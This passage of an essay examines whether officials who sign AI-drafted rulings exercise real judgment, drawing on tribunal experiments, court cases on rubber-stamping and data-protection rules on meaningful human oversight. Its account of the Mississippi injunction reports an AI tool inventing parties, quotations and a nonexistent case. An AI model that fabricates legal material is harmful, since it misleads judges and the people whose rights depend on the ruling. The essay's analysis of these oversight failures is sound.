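| What the panel had | Allowed the appeal | Would have adjourned for more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original papers | 24% | 88% |
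| Original papers and film | 60% | 44% |
| Papers and the mother's letter | 50% | 86% |

In real appeals of this kind, tribunals allowed 46% after a hearing and 18% on written evidence alone, but people with stronger cases may be more likely to ask for a hearing. Such self-selection can't explain the gap in the experiment, where every panel had the same case.

Information seems to explain most of the gap. The letter alone raised the success rate from 24% to 50%, and the remaining ten points could easily be chance, since only 30 panels in total decided the two paper versions. A good enough file may help a claimant almost as much as a hearing. But panel members who watched the mother believed her most, and about half of them were very confident in their decision, compared with about a quarter of those who read her letter.

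But the letter contained those details only because somebody had questioned the mother at the original hearing. The claim form hadn't brought them out, though a better form or a chatbot that asked good follow-up questions might have. Thomas and Genn want the government to collect fuller information from the start. A signatory who reads a summary of a thin file is in the same position as the first group of panels, except that those panels knew they were missing something, and most would have adjourned to get it.

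Expecting a hearing may also help keep people's minds open. Before the panels met, 63% of the members who knew they would decide on the original papers alone were inclined to reject the appeal, compared with 51% of those who had read the same papers but expected a hearing.

Government counts for Personal Independence Payment, the allowance's successor, suggest that a fresh look may matter even more than new information. Disability Rights UK's *7 in 10 PIP appeals won on the same evidence* reports 2021 figures for tribunals that overturned a refusal. They reached a different conclusion on substantially the same facts in 59% of cases, and cited convincing oral evidence in 32% and new written evidence in 1%. The number of decisions overturned because of oral evidence rose from 8,800 in 2021 to 11,800 in the first nine months of 2023, according to Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence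 Payment*. Hearing the claimants may have changed how tribunals saw the same facts, but these counts can't show whether it did.

Face-to-face contact doesn't always help the person affected. The advice site Benefits and Work reports that, for the same benefit, face-to-face assessments lead to fewer awards than phone or video assessments. The format may not be the cause, since different people may get different kinds of assessment. Still, an assessor who meets a claimant can notice things that count against the claim as well as for it.

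### Being heard

A hearing can also change what the person affected does. *Remote Adjudication in Immigration* (Eagly, 2015) compared detained immigrants who faced a judge by video with those who appeared in person, using American cases decided in 2011 and 2012. The video group was more likely to be deported because fewer of them applied to stay in the country. Judges granted applications from both groups at about the same rate. Immigrants who appeared in person were 90% more likely to apply and 35% more likely to find a lawyer, after Eagly controlled for factors such as nationality and the judge.

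Her interviews and observations suggest that many people who appeared by video saw the process as unfair and illegitimate. One immigration judge thought they saw a judge as "a big, disembodied head on the television". A claimant who believes software has already decided his appeal may likewise stop trying to explain himself. If so, the referee would get a thinner file, and the draft would look more convincing than it should.

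Other research found an effect on judges too. Legal Aid DC's *Outcomes of Remote Hearings Must Be Studied by Courts* describes a study in which average bail rose sharply in cases that moved to closed-circuit television, with no similar change in live hearings. It adds that video technology has improved much since then. Immigration officials, judges and lawyers who spoke to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, were generally positive about remote hearings between 2022 and 2025, partly because immigrants could reach more lawyers. However, Eagly was concerned with the people who pass through the system, not those who work in it.

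*Evaluating the Impact of Virtual Proceedings in Family Law Matters* (State Justice Institute, 2023) describes a Utah trial that randomly assigned family cases in which people had no lawyer to remote or in-person hearings. In early results reported in the National Center for State Courts' *How hearing mediums impact family law cases*, 84% of litigants who appeared in person felt that the court had treated them fairly, compared with 65% of those who appeared remotely. Remote litigants more often worried that nobody was hearing them.

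In all these studies, a person listened, even if only through a screen, so they don't measure how people feel when the decision-maker hasn't listened at all. Many of those people would never find out. A friendly chatbot could take a claimant's statement, thank him for it and leave him feeling heard, and a referee could then sign the result without reading it. The claimant would be wrong to think the referee had listened. Australian courts have required some officials not only to consider representations but to appreciate who is making them.

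### Someone who could be in your place

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that whoever judges a person should be vulnerable to the same kind of judgment, a condition they call role-reversibility. A juror who convicts someone of theft, for example, could one day be on trial herself. In their view, this gives judgment a sense of "there but for the grace of god" and makes it a form of self-rule, in which citizens judge one another under laws that bind them all. A machine would not meet this standard even if it noticed every relevant fact and left everybody feeling heard.

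Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, say the argument would give us a reason to keep some judgments human even if machines became better in every practical respect.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's test is whether the party *exercising judgment* is vulnerable. A Nevada referee is vulnerable whether or not she reads the case, since she could lose her job, claim benefits and have a colleague rule on her appeal. But if she signs a draft unread, she hasn't exercised any judgment about the claim. The draft came from a model that can't lose a job, and its text would be the same if the referee could never lose hers.

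A referee who may need benefits herself has some reason to want a fair system, and so to complain about a bad tool, even if she never thinks about her own vulnerability. This seems a weak protection for the claimant whose draft is on her screen, since she will probably never face the tool herself and has forty more drafts to sign today. If it were enough that the signer might someday need benefits, DETR's IT administrator could sign the rulings just as well, since he could lose his job too. Somebody has to actually think "there but for the grace of God", and the referee can't think it about this claimant unless she knows what happened to him.

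In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversibility is only a means to other ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. For example, if the aim is to stop judges from imposing burdens they would never accept themselves, a machine with no interests may not need that restraint. But Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks role-reversibility is necessary when humans judge. The reply therefore supports openly replacing the judge more than it supports keeping a human who signs without reading the case.

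### Doubt and mercy

Sonali Chakravarti, who studies juries at Wesleyan University, argued in 2026 that jurors also need to struggle with the decision. She starts from the film *Mercy*, in which an AI judge will execute a police officer within 90 minutes unless he can lower his "guilt score" from 97.5% to 92%. Real jurors have no such score and have to work out what "beyond a reasonable doubt" means and what sort of doubt they have. Their doubt may mean that they need to talk more, or that the evidence isn't good enough. A tool can estimate how much uncertainty there is, but in her view it can't work these things out for them.

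She draws on the legal scholar James Q. Whitman, who traces the standard to medieval Christian jurors who were afraid to judge and punish because they believed this belonged to God. The phrase later gave that hesitation a place in the law. Whitman also suggests that requiring a unanimous verdict gave jurors "moral comfort", because twelve people shared the responsibility.

Chakravarti thinks doubt matters to legitimacy because wrestling with it reminds jurors of their responsibility for the punishment. It doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a jury can agonise for a week and still convict an innocent man. Because her argument doesn't depend on accuracy, it is relevant even to judges who read the file. She says that information from AI can feel like a "salve" for a hard moral decision. A judge may hesitate over a prisoner's release, see that the program rates him high risk, and stop hesitating.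 Other jurors provide relief too, but they have heard the same evidence and will have to live with the same verdict.

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez think mercy is harder to replace than doubt. They consider it central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. A program could shorten sentences when defendants show remorse, but it would be following a rule. Mercy in their sense seems to require someone who could have insisted on the full penalty and chose not to. A judge who signs a lenient recommendation without reading it shortens the prisoner's sentence but hasn't been merciful to him.

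UNC School of Law describes a mock trial with AI jurors at which law professor Eisha Jain pointed out that human jurors can refuse to convict even when the evidence supports guilt. She doubted that an AI system would ever ask why a case was a criminal matter at all. In *Do Judges Need to Be Human?*, Cornes and Sourdin (2018) argue more broadly that judges need intuition, empathy and compassion as well as legal reasoning to respond properly to the people before them.

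### Against empathy

Many people have thought that judges should keep compassion out of their decisions. *Reassessing the Judicial Empathy Debate* quotes *Leviathan*, in which Thomas Hobbes wanted a good judge to set aside "all fear, anger, hatred, love, and compassion". According to an article in the Morning Star, Parliament passes mandatory and minimum sentences partly to restrict judicial compassion, because the public and the press worry that courts are soft on criminals. Much of public administration also treats people impersonally on purpose, so that a claimant's benefit doesn't depend on whether the official likes him.

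This is a good objection to mercy as a general requirement. But it doesn't excuse signing without reading the case, because Hobbes next lists "Patience to hear", diligent attention, and a memory that retains what the judge has heard. A referee who puts her feelings aside still needs to know why the man filed late.

Empathy may also be unfair. In *Do We Need More Empathic Judges?* (Suttie, 2016), the researcher Blix says that we tend to empathise with people who are similar to us, so judges who don't reflect on their empathy risk favouring one side. Role-reversibility has a similar problem, because a judge can most easily imagine herself in the place of someone like her. In *What Happens When “Your Honor” Is a Robot?* (2026), Mystal writes that American courts already weigh whether people are rich or poor, Black or white, before any evidence. Someone who has been treated this way may reasonably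 prefer an official who knows less about him.

Thomas and Genn found no significant link between panel members' decisions and their gender, age, income, ethnicity or religion. That is mildly reassuring, but every panel considered the same mother and son, so the experiment couldn't show whether a different family would have fared worse. Suttie also mentions a study suggesting that judges share the implicit racial biases of other Americans, but can compensate when motivated to pay closer attention to those biases. If that is right, bias is a reason for more careful review. A signatory who doesn't read the case won't favour people like herself, but she also won't notice any such bias in the tool's recommendation.

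Some people would rather not face an official. The Indiana Citizen reports that a survey of about 2,400 civil litigants, most without a lawyer, found a preference for online hearings, although the researcher had expected the opposite. In Utah, about half of the litigants in each format would have liked the other. Both formats had a judge, so these answers don't show that litigants would give up the judge. They do suggest that an office shouldn't force claimants to tell their stories in person, especially if they find it humiliating.

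### Which decisions need it

Empathy is a poor reason to require a human decision-maker when nothing the person affected could say would change the decision. A fishing licence has a fixed price, and a computer can calculate a week's benefit from last year's wages. When the law fixes the penalty, as with a mandatory sentence, the judge can't show mercy, but somebody still has to listen to the defendant's account of what he did.

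The seriousness of a decision and the rank of the person making it are less reliable guides. In *Must a Judge be Human?*, Sourdin and Cornes (2019) expect full automation to be more likely at the lower levels of judging. Yet the tribunal in Thomas and Genn's experiment was at a low level, where few people have lawyers, and a mother's answers about her son's nights could decide the case. If the rules let a referee excuse the man who filed late, she needs to hear his reason before she signs. Otherwise, the legislators who wrote the deadline are the ones who should hear it.

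The referee may not have to meet him. The panels that read the mother's letter made much the same decisions as the panels that watched her, so a colleague could conduct the interview if the referee then reads a full record of it. The tool's summary isn't a safe substitute for that record, because it may leave out the hospital.

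## What have courts required of officials who sign others' work?

In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), the Full Federal Court of Australia had to decide whether a minister may act on a summary of papers he hasn't read, and it held the minister's decision invalid. Developers wanted to build a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia. Aboriginal women objected that the area was sacred to them for reasons they could disclose only to other women, and they put some of those reasons in writing on the condition that only women read them. Robert Tickner, the minister for Aboriginal affairs, therefore did not read the material. He relied on other people's account of it and banned the bridge for 25 years.

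The statute required the minister to "consider" the submissions, and Pasquale quotes two of the judges on what that takes. Justice Burchett wrote that staff could help the minister identify the facts and arguments in the documents, but that he couldn't rely on "an assessment of their worth made by others". Justice Kiefel was stricter. She thought a minister who reads only a summary is considering somebody else's view of the submissions, when Parliament wanted him to form his own.

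A plain list of a claimant's arguments might therefore have been acceptable to Burchett but not to Kiefel. Neither would have accepted one of Nevada's drafts in place of the file, because a draft ruling already contains a judgment about what the evidence is worth. Tickner left the papers unread out of respect for the women, but that motive did not make his decision valid, so the women lost their protection.

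In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), Australia's Full Federal Court reviewed a minister's personal decisions to cancel two men's visas on character grounds. The papers ran to more than 700 pages, and the judges found that he had at most 43 minutes for both cases, or less than four seconds a page. They held that this was too short for the active intellectual process the law required.

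The judges set no minimum reading time, but they inferred from the 43 minutes available that the minister hadn't considered the merits. He gave no evidence of how he had used that time. This method works only in extreme cases. If each file had been 30 pages long, 43 minutes would have seemed enough whether or not he had read them.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the person affected, unusually, wanted an unconsidered decision to stand. Pintarich owed tax and interest for paying late. The tax office sent him a letter naming a lump sum, including interest, to pay by a certain date. After he paid it, the office demanded more interest, arguing that nobody there had decided to waive it. An officer had produced the letter by entering some details into a computer template.

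The Full Federal Court sided with the tax office by two to one. The majority held that a decision generally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that nobody had gone through that process about the interest. Justice Kerr dissented because he thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with automation, and that an agency shouldn't be able to disown a letter on the grounds that an official hadn't gone through that mental process.

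Kerr's worry seems justified. In Tickner's case, the person affected defeated the decision because the official had failed to think, while in Pintarich's the same failure let the agency avoid being bound by its own letter. An office that signs AI drafts unread could try the agency's argument if a draft proved too generous. The argument would probably fail if a referee had signed, since she at least chose to issue the ruling, whereas the tax officer had never meant to deal with the interest.

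### "The one who decides must hear"

American judges stated a similar principle much earlier. In the 1930s, the US Secretary of Agriculture fixed the maximum prices that livestock agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge. The agents sued, claiming that he had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence and knew the case only from talking to his staff. An acting secretary had heard the oral argument.

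In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court accepted that an order would be invalid if the official who made it had not considered the evidence. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear". An examiner could take the evidence, and subordinates could sift and analyse it, but the person who decided had to consider and appraise it. This is close to Burchett's position and much less strict than Kiefel's.

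The case then went back to a lower court, where the Secretary testified that he had dipped into the record to get its drift, read the agents' brief and discussed the matter with officials. In 1938 the Supreme Court struck down the order without deciding whether he had done enough. It did so because the officials who had argued the government's side had also drafted the findings, and the agents had never had a chance to answer them.

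The dispute returned in 1941, over a new order. Lawyers had again questioned the Secretary, this time at length, about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. Justice Frankfurter wrote that the questioning should never have been allowed. Courts don't examine judges about how they reached a judgment, and he thought they owed administrators the same respect.

The 1941 ruling kept the 1936 principle that officials must consider the cases they decide, but made it harder to enforce. Someone who suspects that an official signed without considering the case has to prove it without questioning her, while the court presumes that she did her job. Since *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), courts may question officials after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. But a referee with forty drafts waiting isn't acting in bad faith, and a claimant would usually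 need her testimony to find out that she hadn't read the draft in his case.

Frankfurter's rule keeps officials from having to testify about every contested order, which would leave them little time to make new ones. Their testimony might also be unreliable, as the interviews with the pilots in the false-alert experiment showed. But the rule gives careless officials the same protection as careful ones.

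American courts have tolerated rubber-stamping in other areas too. Walters suggests in Jotwell that judges and lawmakers may have understood that they lack the tools for a general law on the subject. He also sees signs that this could change. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court said that the President can't delegate the obligation to supervise, and an official who approves others' work unread is hardly supervising it. But the Court had earlier not objected when the Securities and Exchange Commission responded to doubts about its in-house judges by ratifying their past rulings.

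### Judges and magistrates who sign drafts

Courts have explicitly barred magistrates from rubber-stamping search warrants. In *Aguilar v. Texas* (1964), two police officers swore that they had reliable information from a credible person that there were drugs in a man's house, and a justice of the peace signed the warrant. The Supreme Court held it invalid because the officers had given him no facts from which to judge whether the informant was right. The Court said a magistrate must assess the facts for himself and may not serve merely as a "rubber stamp for the police". It loosened its test for informants' tips in 1983 but kept that principle.

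An officer who swore only that a facial recognition program had matched a woman's photograph would also be asking the magistrate for blind trust. The magistrate would need to know at least how often the program is wrong and what other evidence pointed to the woman.

Courts can enforce the rule most easily when the sworn statement is as thin as the one in *Aguilar*. If the statement contains enough facts, a warrant that the magistrate signed without reading looks the same as one the magistrate studied for an hour. Courts can also invalidate a warrant if the magistrate entirely abandoned the judicial role, but people whose homes the police have searched seldom know what happened when the magistrate signed.

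Courts have been lenient with judges who sign findings of fact written by the winning side's lawyers. In *United States v. El Paso Natural Gas Co.* (1964), a trial judge announced that the company had won and asked its lawyers to write the findings. They sent him 130, and he adopted them all word for word. The Supreme Court disapproved, but said that the findings, though "not the product of the workings of the district judge's mind", were "formally his" and would stand if the evidence supported them. In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), the Court confirmed that even findings copied verbatim get the usual deference on appeal.

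In *Anderson*, the judge first told both sides who had won and why, and the losing side could object to the draft in detail. The judge had therefore reviewed the case before adopting someone else's wording, much as Birss did with his ChatGPT paragraph. But the rule also covers judges who neither explain their decision first nor allow objections to the draft.

Death penalty cases in Harris County, Texas, are an extreme example of judges signing others' work. When prisoners there challenged their convictions or sentences after trial, local judges ruled on the disputed facts. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Rubberstamping* summarises a 2018 study by Jordan Steiker, James Marcus and Thea Posel, which found that judges adopted the prosecutors' proposed findings in 96% of the cases with contested facts. Of the 40 judges with reliable data, 34 adopted every proposed finding word for word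 in every case. Judges themselves wrote only two of the 185 opinions that refused a hearing.

Besides the agreement rate, Steiker and his colleagues reported that judges sometimes signed the prosecutors' findings within a day and left spelling mistakes in place, and that in many cases the record contradicted the findings.

In one case, Judge Renee Magee received 204 proposed findings about the prisoner Ray Freeney, based on more than 800 pages of testimony. She adopted them verbatim the next day, before the defence could respond. Even in a full eight-hour day, she would have had less than two and a half minutes for each finding, though she may have remembered the testimony.

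Once a judge signs such findings, they become the state court's findings, and federal courts have to presume that they are correct. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, deferred to Magee's findings and ruled against Freeney. The signature had turned one side's version of the facts into an official one that later judges had to respect, just as a Nevada court has to respect a referee's findings.

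### The Mississippi order

In October 2026 the same appeals court dealt with a judge's order that contained AI-made errors. In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal trial judge in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, counts 11 plaintiffs in the order who had never joined the case, two defendants nobody had sued, and statements from four people who may not exist. The order also quoted phrases that don't appear in the law.

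The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. Wingate took the order off the public docket and replaced it, and in August he ruled that he wasn't obliged to explain what had gone wrong, according to Law360. In October, after a senator had asked, he explained in a letter to the head of the courts' administrative office that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search and writing tool, to help draft the order (Wingate, 2025). He said an early draft had gone onto the docket without the usual reviews, which he called "a lapse in human oversight", but he didn't say whether he had read the draft himself.

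The letter also promised that a second clerk would review every draft before it reached him, and that staff would attach a printout of each case cited. Attaching printouts would have caught an error still in the replacement order, which cited a school case, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, that doesn't exist. The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Federal Judge’s Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025) had reported the fake case in July, but Wingate incorporated the order into a longer-lasting injunction that August. The citation was still there when the appeal came up for argument a year later.

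On 22 October 2026, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction and ordered the district's chief judge to reassign the case. The plaintiffs could still ask for a rehearing, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026).

A law firm writing in The Legal 500 (*LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL*, 2026) takes the ruling to mean that federal judges can't rely on "AI slop". That is right about fabrications, but the passages the firm quotes don't ban drafting with AI. Judge Jerry Smith, who wrote the opinion, had two main complaints, which served different purposes.

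The injunction was overturned because of Smith's objection to the legal analysis. Supreme Court precedent required Wingate to determine what the law covers and weigh its unconstitutional applications against its constitutional ones. Smith found that Wingate had disregarded this requirement and assumed that certain books and programmes were in danger because the plaintiffs said so, "without any independent legal analysis whatsoever" (Stieber, 2026, *Appeals Court Allows Mississippi Ban On DEI, Removes Judge Over AI Use*). Smith meant independent of the plaintiffs, not of the AI software. A judge who had never used AI could have made the same mistake, and the judges in Harris County treated prosecutors' findings in a very similar way.

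The appeals court reassigned the case because of the fabrications and Wingate's reaction to them. Under one of its two tests for reassignment, it asks whether the original judge would struggle to set aside his earlier views, whether a new judge is needed for the sake of appearances, and how much work reassignment would waste. Smith wrote that Wingate had cut the invented facts from his order without explaining why the order should still stand. He also thought a judge so embarrassed would be tempted to prove he had been right all along.

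Smith's reasons would apply just as well if the clerk had made everything up without AI, though the use of AI clearly affected how the panel approached the case. Before the hearing, the panel asked the lawyers to discuss reassignment "especially in light of the use of AI by the district court", as MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use* reports. In the opinion, Smith suggested that, "being charitable", the judge's "AI agent" might have manipulated the law.

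In February 2026, another Fifth Circuit judge, Edith Jones, had come closer to objecting to AI itself. In a footnote reprinted by the software vendor JetStream, she warned that the public must not perceive that federal judges "outsource our judgment to AI tools". The footnote was an aside about a trial judge's newspaper interview, and Jones wasn't sure that he had used AI in the case before her.

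Also, only two of the three judges supported Smith's criticisms. The third, Catharina Haynes, joined only the last paragraph, which vacates the injunction and reassigns the case because of "extraordinarily grave errors".

According to the Star-Herald, the plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the AI draft's errors shouldn't matter because Wingate had decided to block the law before the draft existed. If so, Wingate, like Birss, had made his decision before the AI wrote anything, but Birss could have defended his paragraph. Wingate had the chance to say which true facts had persuaded him in July, but he said only that the errors hadn't mattered.

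*5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* (Brewer, 2026) reports that one of the judges at the hearing asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations hadn't swayed Wingate. Nobody could question him about it, so the panel drew its conclusions from his orders and his lack of explanation, much as the Australian judges had drawn theirs from the minister's 43 minutes.

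### Time, reading, judgment and text

These rulings differ both in what they demand of a signatory and in the evidence that judges look at.

| Ruling or rule | What the signatory has to do | What judges examine |
|---|---|---|
| *Tickner* and *Carrascalao* | Know the submissions and weigh them personally | Which papers reached the minister, and when |
| *Pintarich* | Reach a conclusion, or there is no decision | How the letter came about |
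| *Morgan* (1936 and 1941) | Consider the evidence, with help from staff | The order and the record, but not the official's mind |
| Search warrants | Judge independently whether the facts justify a search | Mostly the officer's sworn statement |
| Adopted findings | Sign findings that the evidence supports | The findings and the record |
| *Jackson Federation* | Give true facts and a real legal analysis | The orders, and how the judge dealt with the errors |

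None of these courts required a minimum review time. In *Carrascalao*, the time spent mattered only as evidence that the minister couldn't have read the papers. The duty to read is strongest in Australia, but there it applied to ministers required by statute to consider the material, so it may not extend to every official who signs many forms.

Nearly all the courts say they want independent evaluation, but judges who examine only the text will accept a well-supported one whether or not anyone evaluated anything. American law leans toward examining only the text. Pasquale notes that American agencies have to articulate a satisfactory explanation connecting the facts to the choice, whereas Australian ministers have to consider the material. He takes the word "articulate" to imply thought. In practice, a language model can supply the explanation, and courts will rarely learn whether the official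 thought the decision through.

Reviewing the text catches some nominal sign-offs. A false quotation or non-existent case is easy to find once somebody looks it up, but missing testimony is much harder to notice. Better drafting tools would also make rubber-stamping harder to detect. The Harris County researchers detected it partly from copied typing errors, which a model is unlikely to leave behind. The software might record when the signatory opened a draft and when she approved it. An American judge could read that log without questioning anyone, though a short interval would prove little if the signatory already knew the case.

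A referee who held the hearing herself has already met the literal wording of *Morgan* when she receives a draft decision. If she signs the draft unread and it is sound, an American court will almost certainly uphold it. Under a statute like Tickner's, an Australian court could overturn the decision however good the text was, if the person affected could prove that the official had not read it. British and Australian courts also forbid officials to fetter their discretion, which means binding themselves in advance instead of judging each case. Pasquale cites the legal scholar Yee-Fui Ng's view that this rule could apply to an official who relies too heavily on software. According to Ng, American law has no such rule.

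## When do data protection and AI laws count human involvement as real?

The Australian ministers lost because a statute required them to consider what people had submitted. What the human did with a case also matters under data protection law, but there it determines which rules the organisation has to follow and which rights the person affected has. That law covers banks and employers as well as governments.

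Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, express their view and contest the decision.

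It must also give him meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU Court of Justice explained this requirement in a 2025 case about a customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. The company that ran the check had to explain, in terms the customer could follow, the procedure and principles it had actually applied.

These rights apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a banker looks at a credit score and then refuses a loan, Article 22 gives the applicant no right to have a human look at the application, because a human supposedly already has.

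### Symbolic humans

In guidelines first adopted in 2017, European data protection regulators wrote that human oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply a computer's result without any real influence on it, the decision still counts as solely automated. The British regulator was giving similar advice by 2019, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

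The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to Uber in April 2023. Uber had closed the accounts of several drivers it accused of fraud. It said its staff had investigated them, which would have put the closures outside Article 22. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal judges found Uber hadn't shown that its staff's involvement was much more than a purely symbolic act.

The drivers in Amsterdam benefited from not having to prove what had happened in Uber's offices. When they disputed Uber's account, Uber, which employed the reviewers and kept the records, had to support it with evidence. An American claimant would have had to overcome the presumption that the official had considered his case.

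A much larger Uber case followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000. The complaint came from a French human rights association representing more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the French regulator CNIL. Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers suspected of fraud, such as taking detours to inflate fares. The authority also found that computers sometimes permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. Uber denies this, says it never permanently closed an account without human review, and plans to appeal.

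The authority mainly complained that no human had taken part, so the fine does little to clarify how much review would have been enough. If Uber proves on appeal that employees reviewed the closures, the judges may have to examine what that review involved, as the Amsterdam court did.

### When the score is the decision

In the SCHUFA case, the EU Court of Justice looked at the tool's influence rather than the reviewer's effort. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a poor score for someone who then couldn't get a loan. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency described its method only in general terms and argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

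In December 2023 the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the lender would have to explain the refusal without knowing how the score worked, and the agency that did know wouldn't have to explain it. The Court relied on the German judges' finding that a low score led the lender to refuse in almost all cases.

That finding is a kind of agreement rate, so it can't show whether anyone at the bank reviewed a case. The Court didn't need to settle this. If applicants with low scores almost never get loans, the score matters enough that they should be able to find out how it works, even if a banker spent an hour on each file.

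The law is less clear when the same organisation runs the tool and employs the reviewer. In SCHUFA, the score came from a separate company, and the Court worried that neither company would be responsible for the decision. If a benefits agency's staff sign drafts written by its own software, a claimant could argue that the draft was the real decision. But the agency has both the software and the file, so it could explain the refusal itself, and a judge might see no gap in responsibility.

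### Has Article 22 changed?

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian chamber of labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban on solely automated decisions. By March 2026, the governments negotiating in the Council of the EU seemed to have dropped the change from their draft, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

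The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists no change to Article 22, though a summary could have left one out. Negotiations with the European Parliament begin only once its members agree their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Article 22 therefore still has its original wording.

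### The British test

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. Under the version in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This definition puts into law the regulators' earlier advice that token gestures do not count as human involvement.

Parliament also made it easier to automate decisions. According to Inside Privacy, the regulator describes the reform as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". An organisation may now automate most significant decisions if it informs people, hears their side, provides human intervention on request and lets them contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data.

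The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance in March 2026 on when human involvement is meaningful. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists five criteria (ADM is automated decision-making). They are easiest to understand through a hypothetical case in which a British benefits office copies Nevada's arrangement, with a model that drafts rulings and an officer who signs them.

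The officer has to review the decision while she can still change it and before it applies to the claimant. She easily meets this requirement because no letter goes out until she signs. A colleague who looks only at complaints afterwards wouldn't meet it.

The officer must also be able to influence the outcome and have the discretion and authority to change it. If she may rewrite drafts, she meets both conditions on paper, as the Polish counsellors did, though they hardly ever changed a profile. The ICO's criteria don't include a manageable caseload. A regulator could decide that an officer with three minutes per case can't really influence anything, but the office could point to her formal powers.

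The officer must have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. This may be the hardest criterion to meet, because offices can't always find out how their tools work, as in Poland and Catalonia. An office that buys such a tool can't train its officer properly, however much time it gives her.

Finally, she must take into account the relevant data and factors "on which the decision was based". This wording doesn't cover evidence the model overlooked. If the model missed a claimant's evidence that his employer had halved his hours, an officer could check everything the draft was based on without finding the omission. Under the older European guidelines, the reviewer should consider all the relevant data, which would protect him better.

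The ICO wants the reviewer to meet the criteria for every decision about a person, and wants organisations to record how she was involved. Spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions nobody checked had no human involvement. If an officer reads drafts carefully in the morning but signs them unread by late afternoon, the decisions she signed unread would be automated. A director who audits the tool and then approves its rulings in batches would be automating all of them. The ICO doesn't count designing or building a system as involvement in its decisions, and auditing a system involves no more review of individual cases than building it does.

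Entering the data does not count as real human involvement if the system then decides. That would rule out most of what the Polish counsellors did, even when they steered the result through the answers they chose.

One of the draft's examples sets a lower standard. An employer's clocking-in system flags a worker for repeated lateness, and a human resources manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement, but doesn't describe the review. The manager might only check that the system counted five late arrivals correctly, whereas the worker would probably want her to ask about the reasons, such as whether the trains had been running.

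No final version of the ICO's draft guidance has been announced. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO had indicated that it would publish the final guidance that summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. A code of practice that courts must take into account isn't expected before 2027. Until then, an organisation that disagrees with the ICO's criteria can argue that it is bound only by the statute, which doesn't list them.

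### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires suppliers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many that sort job applicants, assess benefit claims or help judges. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its recommendations. The organisation that uses the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

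The duties in Article 14 mostly concern what an overseer is able to do. Suppose a supplier builds a screen that shows the evidence beside each draft, warns about automation bias and has a large button for rejecting the draft. The supplier may have complied fully with Article 14 even if the officer at the benefits office never reads past the first line. Under the British test, by contrast, her failure to read would make the decision solely automated.

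Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. A rule like this might have helped Angela Lipps, whom police arrested over a false match. But EU or national lawmakers may exempt police and border authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate, so it may not apply where a false match does the most damage.

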